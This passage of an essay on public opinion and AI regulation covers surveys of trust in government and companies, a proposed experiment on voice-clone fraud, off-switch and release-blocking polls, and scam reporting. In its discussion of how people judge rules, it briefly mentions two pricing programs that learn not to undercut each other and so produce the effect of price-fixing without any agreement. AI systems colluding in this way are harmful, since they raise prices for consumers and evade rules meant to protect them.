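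When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked who should manage risks from advanced AI, more than half of both voters and experts chose an answer that combined international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations. About 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose technology companies. Voters were also more wary of national governments than experts were. The question was about advanced AI in general, so the answers don't show who people think should deal with specific harms, such as theft using a cloned voice.

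Experiments in the philosophy of law give some idea of how people decide whether a rule covers an unusual case. A classic puzzle is what counts as a vehicle under a sign banning vehicles from a park. *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) found that a rule's wording and purpose both affected whether people thought someone had broken it, and that wording mattered more. Fraud with a cloned voice fits both the wording and the purpose of a ban on fraud, so most people would probably consider it illegal. They might be less sure about two pricing programs that learn not to undercut each other, because the effect is the same as price-fixing but there is no agreement.

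Researchers could test the normal-mechanisms argument directly by describing the same scam to all participants, telling half that a person wrote the messages and half that an AI system did. Some people in each half would also be told how rarely the authorities catch such offenders. All participants would then say whether the scam was illegal and divide $100 million between fraud investigators, faster freezing of stolen payments, testing of AI models before release, and a refund to taxpayers. With about 390 people in each of the four groups, or some 1,600 in all, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points between any two groups.

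If people divided the money the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the messages, that would suggest they see AI as just another tool for fraud. If they spent more on testing models only when AI was involved, that would be evidence that they want AI-specific rules. Learning about weak enforcement might also lead people to spend more on investigators in both versions, in which case their main complaint would be about enforcement capacity.

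### Confidence in the government

Americans who want the government to regulate AI often doubt that it will do so well. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports on a separate survey in spring 2025 that asked about trust instead of confidence. In that survey, 47% had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 44% had a lot or some. According to Stanford HAI, a 2025 Ipsos survey found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed.

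This confidence seems to depend partly on which party is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. Many of these people were probably judging the president as much as the agencies that deal with AI, so their answers could reverse again after another election even if those agencies work just as well as before.

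Low confidence in government doesn't settle whether to adopt new rules, because the same government that may be unable to write a sensible test for AI models also has to investigate fraud and collect fines under existing law. Pew Research Center also found that 59% of Americans lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, so many people trust neither the regulators nor the companies.

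Some polls combine a prediction with a preference. The Civic Health and Institutions Project asked Americans whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Stanford HAI reports that 41% said not far enough, 27% said too far, and about a third were unsure. The answers depend on what people expect Congress to do as well as what they want, so two people who want the same law can answer differently if only one expects Congress to act.

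Pollsters could better find out what people expect by asking for numbers that someone can check, such as how many of every hundred scammers are punished or how long a bank takes to freeze a stolen payment. They could then compare the answers with official records where they exist. People who thought the police caught half of all scammers might feel differently about existing law after learning the real figure.

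### How much weight public opinion deserves

Governments have good reason to take the public's views seriously, because the public bears the risk. Most people who might suffer from a pandemic or lose their savings to a voice-cloning scam never agreed to that risk. How much risk they should have to accept, and who should pay for the harm, are partly moral questions, and knowing how AI works gives an expert no special authority on them. Slovic made a similar point in defence of laypeople, who care about fairness and consent as well as the expected number of deaths.

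These views also look fairly stable. In the Maryland surveys, support for government testing of AI programs that make important decisions about people was 81% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. In the 17 countries that the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, 71% thought AI regulation was necessary each time.

Most of the polls leave out a policy's drawbacks and how it would work, which is a reason to read them with caution. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Voters didn't have to say who would control the switch or what would happen to a hospital that depended on the system. In Verasight's poll, 80% of respondents would let the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. That wording assumes officials already know which systems are risky. When the White House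 banned access to Mythos in June 2026, it had no agreed tests for deciding that.

A popular rule may also do little about the harm people have in mind. In the Maryland survey, 80% wanted everyone who shares a deepfake publicly to label it. Labels could help viewers of a political advertisement, but a fraudster who uses a fake voice to imitate someone's daughter on the phone won't label the call. California's legislators unanimously passed their ban on AI-written comments under false names, but it doesn't cover comments forged without AI.

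Public opinion is a better guide to the aims of policy than to its methods. Everyone's view counts on whether a bank or its customer should bear the loss from a scam, but setting the maximum refund requires evidence about claims and about which payment companies could pay them and stay in business. A legislature could accept the public's demand for action on AI-assisted fraud and still conclude that a general duty on banks would do more than a rule about AI.

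Enforcement also depends on people knowing where to report harm. In a Gallup survey, 65% of adults said they would not know where to report a scam that cost them $5,000. Victims who do report to federal authorities may not be encouraged to do so again. Only 19% of them were satisfied with the outcome, compared with 34% of those who reported to a bank, though the federal figure is based on just 59 cases. Hiring more investigators would help scam victims only if they knew where to report and thought reporting was worthwhile.
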